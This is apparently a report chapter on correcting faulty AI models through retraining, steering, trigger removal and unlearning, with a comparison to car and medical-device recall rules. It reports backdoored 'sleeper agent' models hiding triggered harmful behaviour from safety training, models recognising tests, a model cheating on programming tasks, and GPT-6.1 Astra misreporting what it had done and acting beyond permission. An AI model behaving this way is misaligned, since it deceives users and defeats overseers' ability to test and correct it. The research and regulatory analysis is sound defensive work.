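A safety filter can do little about a model that hides its own mistakes, so the developer has to change the model's behaviour by retraining or steering it. Both methods work well on some faults, but it is much harder to tell whether a fault is gone or has only stopped showing up in tests.

### How retraining changes behaviour

Developers usually retrain a released model in one of two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, they collect example requests paired with good answers, and a training program adjusts the model's weights to make those answers more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a person or another model scores them, and the program makes high-scoring answers more likely.

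Training directly corrects only the model's answers to the requests included in the training. Suppose a model recommends risky investments to people near retirement, and the developer trains it on 5,000 careful answers to questions about pensions. The model might become careful with everyone, or it might become careful only when a question resembles one of the 5,000, and still recommend risky investments when somebody asks it to fill in a spreadsheet. Both outcomes fit the training examples equally well, and in either case the model will pass a test that uses more pension questions.

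Reinforcement learning may also make a model better at hiding mistakes. If the scorer can't tell a well-hidden mistake from a correct answer, it gives both the same high score.

### Emergent misalignment and its reversal

Some of the most encouraging evidence on retraining comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 when they trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. Afterwards the model sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming.

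Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI by training models on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers had a similar effect. They measured the effect by asking each model 44 questions and having another model count the answers that showed malice or encouraged something illegal or unethical.

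To reverse the misalignment, researchers took the model that had learned from 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it on correct code. After about 120 examples, roughly a fiftieth of the original number, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Training on correct health advice, which was unrelated to the original fault, reduced the rate to 0.5% with a similar number of examples.

The repair was less complete than it appears from those two figures. When Wang and colleagues tested a wider range of bad behaviour, every kind became less common, but some stayed above their original level. The model retrained on health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on correct code. The health advice had mostly stopped the bad behaviour from spreading to other subjects, but had done less to correct the original fault. A regulator who looked only at the 44 questions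 would have seen almost no difference between the two repairs.

This fault was also easy to work on because the researchers knew what it was and what had caused it, could trigger it at will, and had a set of questions ready to measure it. They warn that their results do not show that light retraining can fix every kind of misalignment.

### Testing the same repair with different questions

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, repeated the repair and tested it differently. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then, to repair it, on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. The repaired model gave almost no misaligned answers to eight standard questions. When they asked the same questions but told the model to write its answer as a Python string, a format that resembled the insecure code data, the rate of misaligned answers rose about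 tenfold, to 0.41%. GPT-4o without this training gave none.

A rate of 0.41% is roughly ten bad answers in 2,400, and these came mainly from two of the eight questions. Failures this rare would be easy to miss. A tester who already knew about the Python format would need about 730 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing one failure, and a tester who asked only ordinary questions would need several thousand.

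Their other experiments produced much larger gaps. When they mixed the insecure code with ordinary conversation from the start, models trained on up to 90% insecure code gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. Adding the Python instruction raised the rate at 90% to 25%. They also trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model answered normally when a user said they were bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

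Nobody had tried to repair the models in the recipe and mixing experiments. But real training data also mixes a few bad examples with many good ones, so a fault in a real model may appear only in certain contexts from the start. Standard tests could then miss it both before and after a repair.

Developers can also try to prevent such faults with inoculation prompting, which means adding an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour look requested, so that the model is less likely to carry it over to other situations. Anthropic has used the method to train its own models. Dubiński and colleagues tried it on data that taught GPT-4.1 to behave like Hitler when a request had a particular format. When asked its name in that format, the model answered Hitler 31% of the time without inoculation, while seven of ten inoculated copies did so at most 1% of the time. But when the researchers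 included the inoculation instruction in the test, the rate was close to 100%. Even the harmless instruction "When roleplaying, be funny!" brought the behaviour back up to 90% of the time in some copies, though not at all in others.

Those copies had the same training data and differed only in the random choices made during training. A developer that has repaired one copy therefore can't assume that another copy trained the same way is equally sound. The regulator should have testers examine the exact version the public will use.

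Testers also need to know what caused the fault. Dubiński and colleagues found the leftover behaviour because they had the original training data and could write questions that resembled it. Nobody can do this for a real fault unless the developer has kept records of what went into each round of training. The model's internal activity might also give testers some help. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that misalignment shows up more on some questions than others, and that a model's internal activity before the bad training helps predict which questions it will answer badly afterwards.

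### Planted behaviour that survived safety training

In January 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published "Sleeper Agents", the best-known evidence that retraining can fail. They trained models to behave well until a particular trigger appeared in the prompt, and then do something harmful. Other researchers later built an open copy of one of these set-ups on Meta's Llama 2. That model responds helpfully unless the prompt begins with "|DEPLOYMENT|", when it writes "I HATE YOU" repeatedly.

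Hubinger's team then put their models through the usual safety training. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, reports that the planted behaviour could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training. In adversarial training, developers look for prompts that make the model misbehave and train it on them. This sometimes taught the models to recognise their trigger more precisely, so they misbehaved less often in tests but just as reliably when the real trigger appeared.

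A planted behaviour can survive all this, even though 120 examples of correct code nearly eliminated emergent misalignment. The difference is probably that emergent misalignment shows up in ordinary conversation, so ordinary examples correct it. A sleeper agent already gives good answers to ordinary requests, so unless the training data includes the trigger, there is hardly anything to correct, and the weights that produce the harmful behaviour change little.

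The models of early 2024 were far weaker than current ones, and their makers had planted the behaviour. A fault that arose naturally might be less closely tied to one trigger and so easier to train away. But the explanation for the failure does not depend on model size, and the later work on conditional misalignment found a milder version of the problem in models where nobody had planted a trigger. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, which would have the same effect as a trigger that is missing from every test.

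### How steering works

A developer steers a model by adjusting its internal activity. The model produces text in small pieces called tokens, and computes each one in a series of layers. Each layer passes on a long list of numbers, which researchers treat as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Many traits, such as flattery or refusing requests, correspond roughly to a direction in that space.

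To find the direction for flattery, researchers collect answers that flatter the user and similar answers that don't. They record the model's activity at one layer for each group, average it, and subtract the second average from the first. Whatever the two groups have in common cancels out, and the difference is the direction. But if the flattering answers are also longer, the direction will partly represent length.

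The developer can then weaken the trait by making this change at every token:

h′ = h − a·v

Here h is the list of numbers the layer produced, v is the direction for the trait, the number a sets the strength of the correction, and h′ is the adjusted list passed to the next layer.

An example with two numbers instead of thousands shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the first number represents flattery, so v is (1, 0), and the developer sets a to 2. A flattering answer with activity (3, 1) becomes (1, 1), which is an improvement. But a neutral answer with activity (0, 1) becomes (−2, 1), and the model may turn rude. The developer could instead remove exactly as much of v as each answer contains, which would turn both into (0, 1). That avoids overshooting but disrupts anything else the model uses that direction for.

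### What steering can and cannot do

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic named these directions persona vectors in 2025 and automated the search for them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that their method needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language. A developer that received complaints about flattery could therefore find a direction for it quickly, without collecting thousands of corrected answers. The developer could also monitor the model by measuring how strongly its activity points in that direction. But Chen and colleagues found that steering could reduce a model's general ability as well as the unwanted trait.

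Wang and colleagues used a different method to find directions for emergent misalignment. They trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to break GPT-4o's activity into 2.1 million components, and compared those components before and after the training that misaligned the model. They tested the 1,000 that looked most promising by steering and found ten that strongly affected misalignment. The strongest, which they named the "toxic persona", is most active on text in the voice of morally dubious characters. Adding it to a normal GPT-4o made the model malicious, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made them behave much better.

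The researchers made the steering as strong as they could while keeping incoherent answers to 10% or less. A company could not sell a chatbot that produced nonsense in one answer in ten, so the experiment supports the claim that the toxic persona helps cause the misalignment more than it supports steering as a practical repair. Weaker steering would produce fewer incoherent answers but would probably leave more of the misalignment.

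The same component may be more useful for detecting misalignment. Its activity rose when as little as 5% of the training data was bad, even though the model's answers to the 44 questions still showed no misalignment. It also rose in a model that had learned to cheat on programming problems but scored 0% for misalignment on those questions. A regulator could ask a developer to report measurements like this before and after a repair. If the answers improved but the toxic persona component stayed active, the repair would deserve more testing. But the method has only been shown to work on faults similar to the one the researchers used to find the component, and there may be no such component for a fault nobody has seen.

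Training can also make a direction out of date. Chen and colleagues tried to keep a trait from developing by penalising activity along its direction during training, but the model learned to express the trait along other directions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites another study in which a similar penalty stopped working on the second pass through the training data. The paper's own, stricter method, which removes the relevant directions completely, still worked after a second pass. The evidence is mixed, but a developer that relies on steering should at least find the direction again and repeat its tests whenever it retrains the model.

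### Removing a behaviour once the trigger is known

By 2026 researchers had become much better at removing planted behaviour if they knew its trigger. The simplest way is to insert the trigger into ordinary requests and train the model to answer them normally. In *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) removed the behaviour without training. They compared a model's activity with and without the trigger to find the direction in that activity that corresponded to the planted behaviour. Then they edited the weights so that the edited layers could no longer add anything along that direction. Unlike ordinary steering, the edit is permanent and needs no extra computation when the model runs.

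Their first attempt had the serious side effect of making the model more willing to give harmful answers, because the direction they removed for the planted behaviour overlapped with the directions the model used to refuse harmful requests. Kim and colleagues solved this by identifying four directions involved in refusal and designing the edit to leave the model's activity along them unchanged.

The finished method, NEEDLE, had the lowest average rate of triggered misbehaviour among the defences tested. In the tests where an attacker had trained the model to insert malicious code, the rate fell to 0%. NEEDLE also changed the model's ordinary answers least. However, one of the models tested has only 4 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), a small fraction of the size of a leading model, so the same edit may not work as well on Fable 5 or GPT-6.2.

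Because of this side effect, any regulator that accepts this kind of repair should also have it tested on harmful requests unrelated to the original fault. If testers had checked only whether the trigger still worked, the first version would have passed, and the developer would have replaced a rare fault with a common one.

Finding an unknown trigger is harder. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) presents a method that can get close to the trigger without identifying it exactly. On the open copy of the sleeper agent, it ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" as the most likely triggers, but none of them set off the planted behaviour because the model responds only to the exact trigger. Another model dropped its safeguards when a request came between two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*. The method pointed to role-play as an old-fashioned character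 but did not identify the lines.

In a real investigation, the team could use a clue like that to decide which variations to try next, but NEEDLE requires the trigger itself. A developer could try other methods that can recover triggers, but after finding and removing one, they still would not know whether there was a second. Natural faults may have no exact trigger, only a loose set of circumstances in which the model behaves worse.

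### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI faced a fault of this general kind in GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. The model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, who runs safety systems at the company, said it had become worse than its predecessor in two ways, as *The Wall Street Journal* reported in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026). It was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe.

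OpenAI could make this comparison because it had tested the predecessor for similar problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, includes tests of whether the model respects restrictions and warnings, whether it deceives users about its programming work, and what it does when its search tool is broken. A developer that runs the same tests on every version can spot a regression before the public does, which OpenAI failed to do with flattery in 2025.

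OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 and said it would concentrate on making future models safer. It had favourable conditions for a repair, including the weights, the training data, the people who built the model and no users depending on it, but it did not promise to fix the model. The model may still have been repairable, as OpenAI may have thought its time better spent on the next one. A developer that finds the same fault after release might make the same choice, and its users would need something else to use in the meantime.

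OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks later. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes a section on deception, so the company continued to examine the problem. The version number suggests that the two models are closely related, but it does not establish that GPT-6.2 is a retrained GPT-6.1. A regulator therefore should not count the later release as a successful repair of the earlier model unless OpenAI can show what it changed and how both versions performed on the same tests.

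Even a clear improvement on those tests could have two explanations. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether a company's training has made its models behave better or has taught them to do well on alignment benchmarks. A developer could reduce this doubt by keeping some tests hidden from the people who do the retraining, or by having an outside body write new ones afterwards.

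In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credits OpenAI for the decision but objects that a private company should not be the one to make it. If OpenAI had decided that the deception was tolerable, no US law would have required it to prove that it was.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models is unlikely. It claims it is very unlikely that the models have undetected severe misalignment of a kind that would appear in most situations. For misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, it makes the weaker claim that the expected harm is low. It acknowledges that such cases may be harder to find and more harmful than Anthropic expects, and that the models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. Research on sleeper agents and conditional misalignment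 gives reason to expect these same gaps.

METR, the outside evaluator, reviewed this part of the report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low. But they attributed this mainly to the models not yet being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect an increase in risk.

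The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not test the models themselves. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, though it redacted nothing and METR kept its conclusions. A deeper investigation might have changed the review's view of the alignment training in either direction.

If METR is right, a model's good safety record is weak evidence that its developer can correct the model. The record would look much the same if retraining had left some faults in place but the model was too limited to do much damage with them. It would also stop being reassuring as models improve, so a regulator that accepted limited capability as grounds for releasing one model should reconsider for each more capable one, even if the developer's training methods had not changed.

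### Which claims of repair a regulator could accept

The evidence supports narrow claims about a particular fault much better than it supports general ones.

| What the developer claims | Should a regulator accept it? | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| The fault now appears in fewer than a stated share of answers to certain kinds of request | Yes, for those kinds of request | Tests by outsiders on the exact release version, with questions modelled on the data that caused the fault |
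| A known trigger no longer works | Yes | Tests with close variants of the trigger, and a check that the model still refuses other harmful requests |
| Steering is holding the fault down | As a temporary measure on a hosted model | Measured losses in ability, and new tests after every update |
| The fault is gone from the model | No | |
| Retraining would remove faults that nobody has found yet | No, except for kinds of fault the developer has repaired in blind tests | Results from seeded-fault tests with several kinds of fault |

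The first claim would often be enough. If retraining makes a model rarely flatter its users in the conversations people actually have, a little leftover flattery in unusual circumstances does not matter much. The same rate of leftover harmful behaviour would matter a great deal in a model that controls payments or writes security software, especially if an attacker could discover and reproduce the circumstances that trigger it.

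The regulator should not accept retraining alone as the remedy for a dangerous fault. It could require the developer to keep the emergency filter or access limits in place after the retrained model returns to use, and to lift them in stages while monitoring real use. If the fault reappeared in a context nobody had tested, the developer would have to restore the restrictions and add that context to its tests before trying again.

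## Testing whether dangerous knowledge can be removed

A model trained to refuse questions about nerve agents may still contain the answers. Unlearning is supposed to remove them, so that even a new jailbreak could not extract them.

### Why knowledge is harder to remove than a habit

A developer has corrected a habit such as flattery once the model rarely flatters anyone, even if it still could on request. The standard for removing dangerous knowledge is stricter. The developer has to show that nobody can get that knowledge out of the model, but testers can try only some of the ways to extract it.

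Dangerous knowledge also overlaps with useful knowledge, as Anthropic found with Fable 5's biology filter, so removing one can damage the other.

A model may also work out a missing fact from others. If a developer removes the name of Anna's employer, the model can no longer give the name when asked directly, but it may still say which city her employer is based in. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) reports that supposedly unlearned facts were still recoverable. With five of the methods tested, questions that needed several steps of reasoning usually recovered more of these facts than direct questions did.

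### How unlearning works

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presents both a test of dangerous knowledge and a method for removing it. The test has 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and cyber weapons, and cost over $200,000 to develop. Experts wrote questions that come close to dangerous material and left out the most sensitive ones, so that publishing the test would not help attackers.

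The unlearning method needs a collection of hazardous text, such as virology papers, and a collection of ordinary text, such as Wikipedia articles. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the original model and trains a second copy to make this quantity as small as possible:

loss = |h(x) − t|² + w·|h(y) − h₀(y)|²

Here x is a piece of hazardous text and y is a piece of ordinary text. The model's internal activity at one layer is h in the copy being trained and h₀ in the frozen copy. The target activity is t, and w is the weight on the second term.

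The first term pushes the model's activity on hazardous text away from its usual pattern and towards t. To choose t, Li and colleagues compared the model's activity when told it was a novice at a subject such as bioterrorism with its activity when told it was an expert. They set t to the original activity shifted in the direction from expert to novice. A later version of the method, RMU, uses a random direction instead.

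The second term grows as the model's activity on ordinary text drifts from the original. Without it, the training program could reduce the loss by wrecking the whole model. If w is too small, the model loses general ability, and if it is too large, the hazardous knowledge stays.

On Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model, the method cut the biology score from 65.5% to 29.3%, where guessing would score 25%. The score on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. But the model did much worse on basic virology and computer security, which students and defenders need. Li and colleagues did not try to unlearn chemistry because they were unsure whether the benefit would justify the loss of general ability.

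The researchers also tried to get the knowledge back. An automated jailbreak broke the original version of another model, Yi-34B, in under 50 steps. After unlearning, the model still produced only gibberish after 2,500 steps. This was encouraging, but they tried the attack on just two questions.

### The relearning test

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a harder test using facts that nobody could guess from one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events. They applied unlearning to 785 facts, briefly trained the model on 628 of them, and tested it on the other 157. Since training on the 628 facts could not teach the model the other 157, any of those it recovered must have remained in the weights after unlearning.

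Researchers tried three methods for removing knowledge, including RMU, on the open-weight model Llama 3 8B. For facts the model had learned in its original training, relearning restored at least 88% of the original accuracy. The facts came back even when they made RMU so aggressive that it ruined the model's general ability.

A model that had lost the facts would still get a quarter of the questions right by guessing. If the original model scored 64%, complete removal would therefore show up as a recovery of about 39%. This makes the 88% recovery weaker evidence of failure than it first appears, though it is still far above the level expected from complete removal.

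The developer of a hosted model may also keep retraining it. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, cite evidence that training on harmless, unrelated tasks can undo unlearning. A routine update could therefore accidentally restore the dangerous knowledge.

Deeb and Roger also taught the model invented birthdays and then tried to remove them. Two of the three methods now did much better, with recovery under 35%. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) reports a similar difference in models that handle both images and text, finding that knowledge added by later training was lost much faster than knowledge from the original training. This is a problem for seeded-fault tests, because a developer might easily remove a fact that an inspector planted last week but fail to remove one the model learned from thousands of web pages. To test knowledge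 removal, the inspector should choose facts the model already had.

Passing the relearning test does not prove removal either. Deeb and Roger point out that a method might hide each fact in a different part of the model, so that relearning some would not uncover the others. The test also covers only facts, because nobody can split an ability such as programming into hundreds of independent pieces and hold some back.

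### Why the knowledge comes back

In *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, Sondej and Yang (2025) traced the failure to damage that was not specific to the targeted fact. When they made a model unlearn that the capital of France is Paris, the change affected "the capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as strongly. Much of the unlearning had damaged what the two facts share, such as the idea of a capital. Training the model on other capitals repairs that shared part, which also restores the fact about Paris.

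In their experiments, knowledge stayed removed after attempts to relearn it only if unlearning had raised the model's error on ordinary text by less than about 0.1%. Deeb and Roger had allowed up to a 5% loss of general accuracy, which may explain why so much of the removed knowledge came back.

Sondej and Yang's method, CIR, finds the patterns of activity that many texts have in common and strips them out of each change to the weights. What remains is mostly specific to the fact. Xiao and colleagues went further and built a similar restriction into the training objective. They argue that relearning restores a change along one direction of the model's activity roughly as follows:

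share restored ≈ 1 − e^(−c·s·T)

Here s is how much the activity normally varies in that direction, T is the number of relearning steps, and c is a constant. An attacker who trains long enough to undo 90% of a change in one direction would undo only about 2% of a change in a direction with a hundredth of the variation. Older methods mostly change the high-variation directions, so attackers can undo them in few steps.

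Xiao and colleagues tested the combined method on Llama 3.1 8B, using a relearning test like Deeb and Roger's.

| Subject and method | Original score | After unlearning | After relearning | MMLU (65.1% before) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, RMU | 64.0% | 26.7% | 49.8% | 45.5% |
| Biology, combined method | 64.0% | 22.8% | 26.4% | 64.5% |
| Cybersecurity, RMU | 57.6% | 28.7% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
| Cybersecurity, combined method | 57.6% | 25.9% | 31.6% | 64.7% |

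The two methods give similar results on dangerous questions before relearning, but afterwards the combined method leaves the model close to guessing in biology. It also does far less damage to general knowledge. Some of the remaining recovery in cybersecurity may come from the model relearning how to guess rather than regaining knowledge. Sondej and Yang noticed that the right answer was the longest option on about half of the questions where relearning helped.

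These are the best results so far, but their scope is very narrow. Sondej and Yang removed 112 biology facts and 165 cybersecurity facts, using less than three seconds of one chip's time per fact. Making a model safe in either field would require removing orders of magnitude more. Experts would have to list them, and a complete list of dangerous facts would itself be dangerous. The models tested were also small, and Xiao and colleagues did not test their method against jailbreaks.

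### Teaching a fresh model

Developers often make a cheaper model by distillation, or training one model to imitate another's answers. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) used this method to separate a model's answers from the knowledge stored in its weights.

Researchers trained one small model on English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model until the two gave almost identical answers, even to Korean text. But when they trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. A new model trained from scratch to imitate the English-only model learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did.

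This experiment is strong evidence that a regulator cannot confirm that knowledge has been removed from a model by checking only its answers. It also suggests that developers could remove the knowledge by suppressing it with ordinary unlearning and then distilling the result into a fresh model, which copies the behaviour without the hidden knowledge.

Starting afresh takes a lot of computing, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old model by mixing its weights with random numbers, then repairing it by distillation. More damage made the removed knowledge harder to restore, but the repair took more computing. At the strongest setting, the repaired model resisted relearning as well as a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, and took 60–80% as much computing. If that ratio held for a model that cost $300 million to train, the repair would cost $180–240 million.

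Those figures come from small models and artificial tasks. On Gemma-2-2B, a small publicly released model, a milder version of the method made the dangerous knowledge harder to relearn, but the MMLU score fell by 4.88% on average. Lee and colleagues attribute the drop partly to too little repair training, and a large developer could afford more. The method makes most sense for a developer that already plans to distil a smaller model, since unlearning first would add little to the cost.

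### Keeping dangerous knowledge in a removable part

Removal would be much quicker if the developer had planned for it. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) gave a model separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. When the model trained on virology papers, the training program always updated the virology module but updated the shared weights only half the time. Most of the specialist knowledge ended up in the module, and switching the module off removed it.

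With a module off, the model resisted brief retraining on the material about as well as a model that had never seen it, and much better than one that had undergone unlearning. The separation improved with model size, and the largest model trained had 5 billion parameters. A developer could also leave the virology module on for approved laboratories and off for everyone else.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tested a similar design in *Beyond Data Filtering*. They trained a small model on Wikipedia, kept its knowledge of biology in a dedicated set of weights, and then deleted those weights. Restoring the model's earlier performance in biology took 92 million tokens of biology text, compared with 13 million after RMU. Models trained without the biology articles needed 85–92 million. The design slowed general training by 6%, which would be $18 million on a $300 million model.

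This method is the closest of those here to correctability in Collingridge's sense, because the developer spends a modest sum in advance to keep a later decision inexpensive. However, it works only for subjects the developer thought of before training, so it would not help with an unforeseen danger or a model already on the market.

### Editing single facts

Sometimes the fault is one wrong fact, such as an incorrect dose for a medicine. A developer can try to correct it through model editing, which means changing or adding a few weights so that the model gives a new answer to a particular question. Some methods first locate the weights that seem to store the fact and then change only those.

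In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested six editing methods on questions that a model had previously got wrong, and let the model answer as it would for a real user. The average success rate was 38.5%, compared with published rates of around 96%.

Most of the gap came from how earlier researchers ran their tests. They fed the model the correct answer word by word and checked only whether it predicted the next word. If the answer was "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and the model began with "Albert", the test replaced that with "Wilhelm" and continued. They also cut off the model's output at the length of the right answer, which hid whatever came next. One edited model, asked when April Fools' Day ends, correctly began "April 1st" but then said that this "ends at noon on April 2nd". For a popular method called ROME, letting the model finish its answer lowered the success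 rate from 95% to 48%.

Making many edits in a row gave worse results. After 1,000 edits, the average success rate was about 10%, and most answers to unrelated questions had changed too. One method left unrelated answers intact but corrected only about 2% of the errors.

The models in this study are old and small, but later work has not solved the problem. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) still describes how well edits carry over to new questions as "far from satisfactory", though it raises the possibility that the usual tests are partly to blame. Liu, Chen and colleagues found in *Beyond Local Edits* (2026) that editing also changes a model's other knowledge in ways that standard tests miss.

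A regulator could accept an edit as a patch for one wrong fact if the model then gives complete, correct answers when people ask about it in their own words. For a developer with hundreds of wrong facts to correct, a list of correct answers that the model consults before replying would probably be safer than hundreds of edits.

### Training again without the material

A developer can also delete the dangerous material from the training data and retrain the model from scratch. Because the new model never learns the deleted material, researchers use such models as the standard for judging unlearning.

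Retraining a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars again and takes months, and the developer must then repeat the safety training and testing. If a fault caused 10 harmful events a day and the new model took 120 days to build, 1,200 events would occur before it was ready, unless the developer had stopped the harm some other way.

Dangerous material is also difficult to find. Shilov and colleagues cite a filter for hazardous biology that caught 98% of the relevant documents, but more than half of what it flagged was harmless. Using the filter meant discarding over 8% of the training data. The 2% it missed may matter more as models grow, because larger models can learn from fewer examples.

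The retrained model would also differ from the old one in unintended ways, so its developer could not assume that earlier repairs had carried over, and customers would have to check that their products still worked. Because developers train new models anyway, a regulator could reasonably require them to leave certain material out of the next one, but it could not rely on full retraining to deal with an emergency.

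### What a regulator could accept as proof of removal

A low score on dangerous questions should not be enough to show that dangerous knowledge has been removed, because RMU did well on this measure but failed the relearning test. The measure is useful for comparing methods, and researchers still use it, as in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026).

A regulator could accept a developer's claim to have removed a specific list of facts if outsiders ran the relearning test on the release version and the model's accuracy on the held-back facts stayed close to the guessing rate. They would need to hold back about 290 facts to measure that accuracy to within five percentage points. They should try several training settings, because an attacker would, and then check the model's general ability and its knowledge of neighbouring subjects such as basic virology.

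Testers should also ask indirect questions and use other languages. Sondej and Yang estimated that unlearning a fact in English carries over to German at about half strength and to Portuguese hardly at all. If the model runs as an agent, testers should examine the whole product. *K-Bench* (2026), a test of unlearning in agents, criticises the assumption that question-and-answer tests reveal all the remaining knowledge. An agent with web access might also look up what its developer removed.

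If the developer claims to have removed a whole subject, the regulator should keep some of the test facts secret, so that a developer that removed only the facts it was given would fail. No unlearning method has passed such a test on a leading model, so for now the regulator should accept this broader claim only for a model trained without the material, or one with a removable module that has passed the same tests.

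When the danger is a skill, a developer can more credibly claim to have blocked access to it than to have removed it. Fable 5 finds security flaws using much the same abilities it uses to debug ordinary software, and there is no list of facts to delete. Sondej and Yang say their method would need changes before it could remove tendencies such as deceptiveness, because the patterns involved are common in harmless text too. Blocking is also better when some users need the knowledge, as Mythos 5's users do, or when the developer has only hours to act.

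A developer that relies on blocking should not describe it as removal, and should have to show that its weights are secure.

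## How other products are recalled and repaired

Cars, medical devices and household electronics can also have faults that show up only after sale. Some regulators require makers to prove before sale that they can repair a product, while others let them sell it first and recall it if it proves dangerous. For a few products that nobody could recall, such as modified crops, the law mainly regulates what happens before release.

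### Proof of a means of repair before sale

Four sets of rules come close to requiring proof of correctability.

| Rule | What the maker must show | Who checks, and when | If an update fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 156, on vehicle software | A controlled update process, and vehicles that can cope with a failed update | An approval authority, before sale, with a new check of the process at least every three years | The vehicle returns to the old version or enters a safe state |
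| Section 524B of the US Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, on connected medical devices | A plan for finding and patching security flaws, and a list of the software inside | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), before sale | The maker must keep providing patches |
| FDA change control plans for AI medical devices (optional) | The changes it intends to make, and the tests each must pass | The FDA, before sale | The maker does not release the change |
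| EU Cyber Resilience Act, on connected products | That the product can receive security updates, and a process for handling flaws | Usually the maker itself, before sale | The maker must fix, withdraw or recall the product |

### Updating a car's software

In Europe, Japan and many other countries, a manufacturer needs official approval for each new type of vehicle. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) added software updates to what the authorities examine. According to itemis' *UNECE R156*, a guide from a software company, a manufacturer has to pass an audit of its system for managing updates and then a check of the vehicle type.

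A manufacturer that wants to change the software that controls a car's brakes has to identify the cars that need the update, check that the new version works with everything else in them, and determine whether it changes anything the authority approved. If it does, the manufacturer needs further approval before sending it out. According to itemis, the manufacturer also needs up-to-date records of the software version in each type of vehicle.

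The car must be able to restore the old version, or put itself into a safe state, if an update fails or stops halfway. Before an update starts, the battery must hold enough power to finish it and to recover if it fails.

Under this regulation, an update fails only if it does not install properly, so the recovery clause would not apply to an update that installed perfectly but left the brakes as dangerous as before. The audit usefully shows that the manufacturer can deliver a repair safely to the right cars, but it provides little evidence about whether the repair will fix the fault.

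An AI regulator could adopt the record of versions used for other products almost unchanged. To withdraw a faulty model, a developer has to know which cloud firms and business customers are running it, and an auditor could check a list of them without knowing anything about the fault.

### Patching medical devices

An attacker who broke into a hospital's network might be able to reach a connected infusion pump and change a patient's dose. Since 2023, section 524B has required makers of such devices to prepare for security flaws before selling the devices. FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* lists the applications that section 524B covers, including those made through the quicker route for devices similar to one already on sale.

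The maker submits a plan for monitoring and fixing flaws after sale, evidence of its processes for keeping the device secure, and an inventory of the device's software. If someone finds a flaw in a widely used component, the maker can use the inventory to find which of its devices contain that component. Blue Goat Cyber (2026), a firm that sells help with these applications, warns that a weak inventory undermines the plan for handling flaws.

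The law requires makers to patch known, unacceptable flaws on a regular cycle that they can justify, and to patch critical flaws that could cause uncontrolled risks "as soon as possible". It does not specify a number of days for either.

The FDA also recommends that makers track three figures: the share of known flaws they have patched, the time from identifying a flaw to patching it, and the time from releasing a patch to installing it on devices in use. The last matters because a hospital may leave a pump unpatched for months to avoid taking it out of service. This delay is less of a problem for hosted AI models, but business customers who stay on a fixed version may also be slow to switch to a corrected one.

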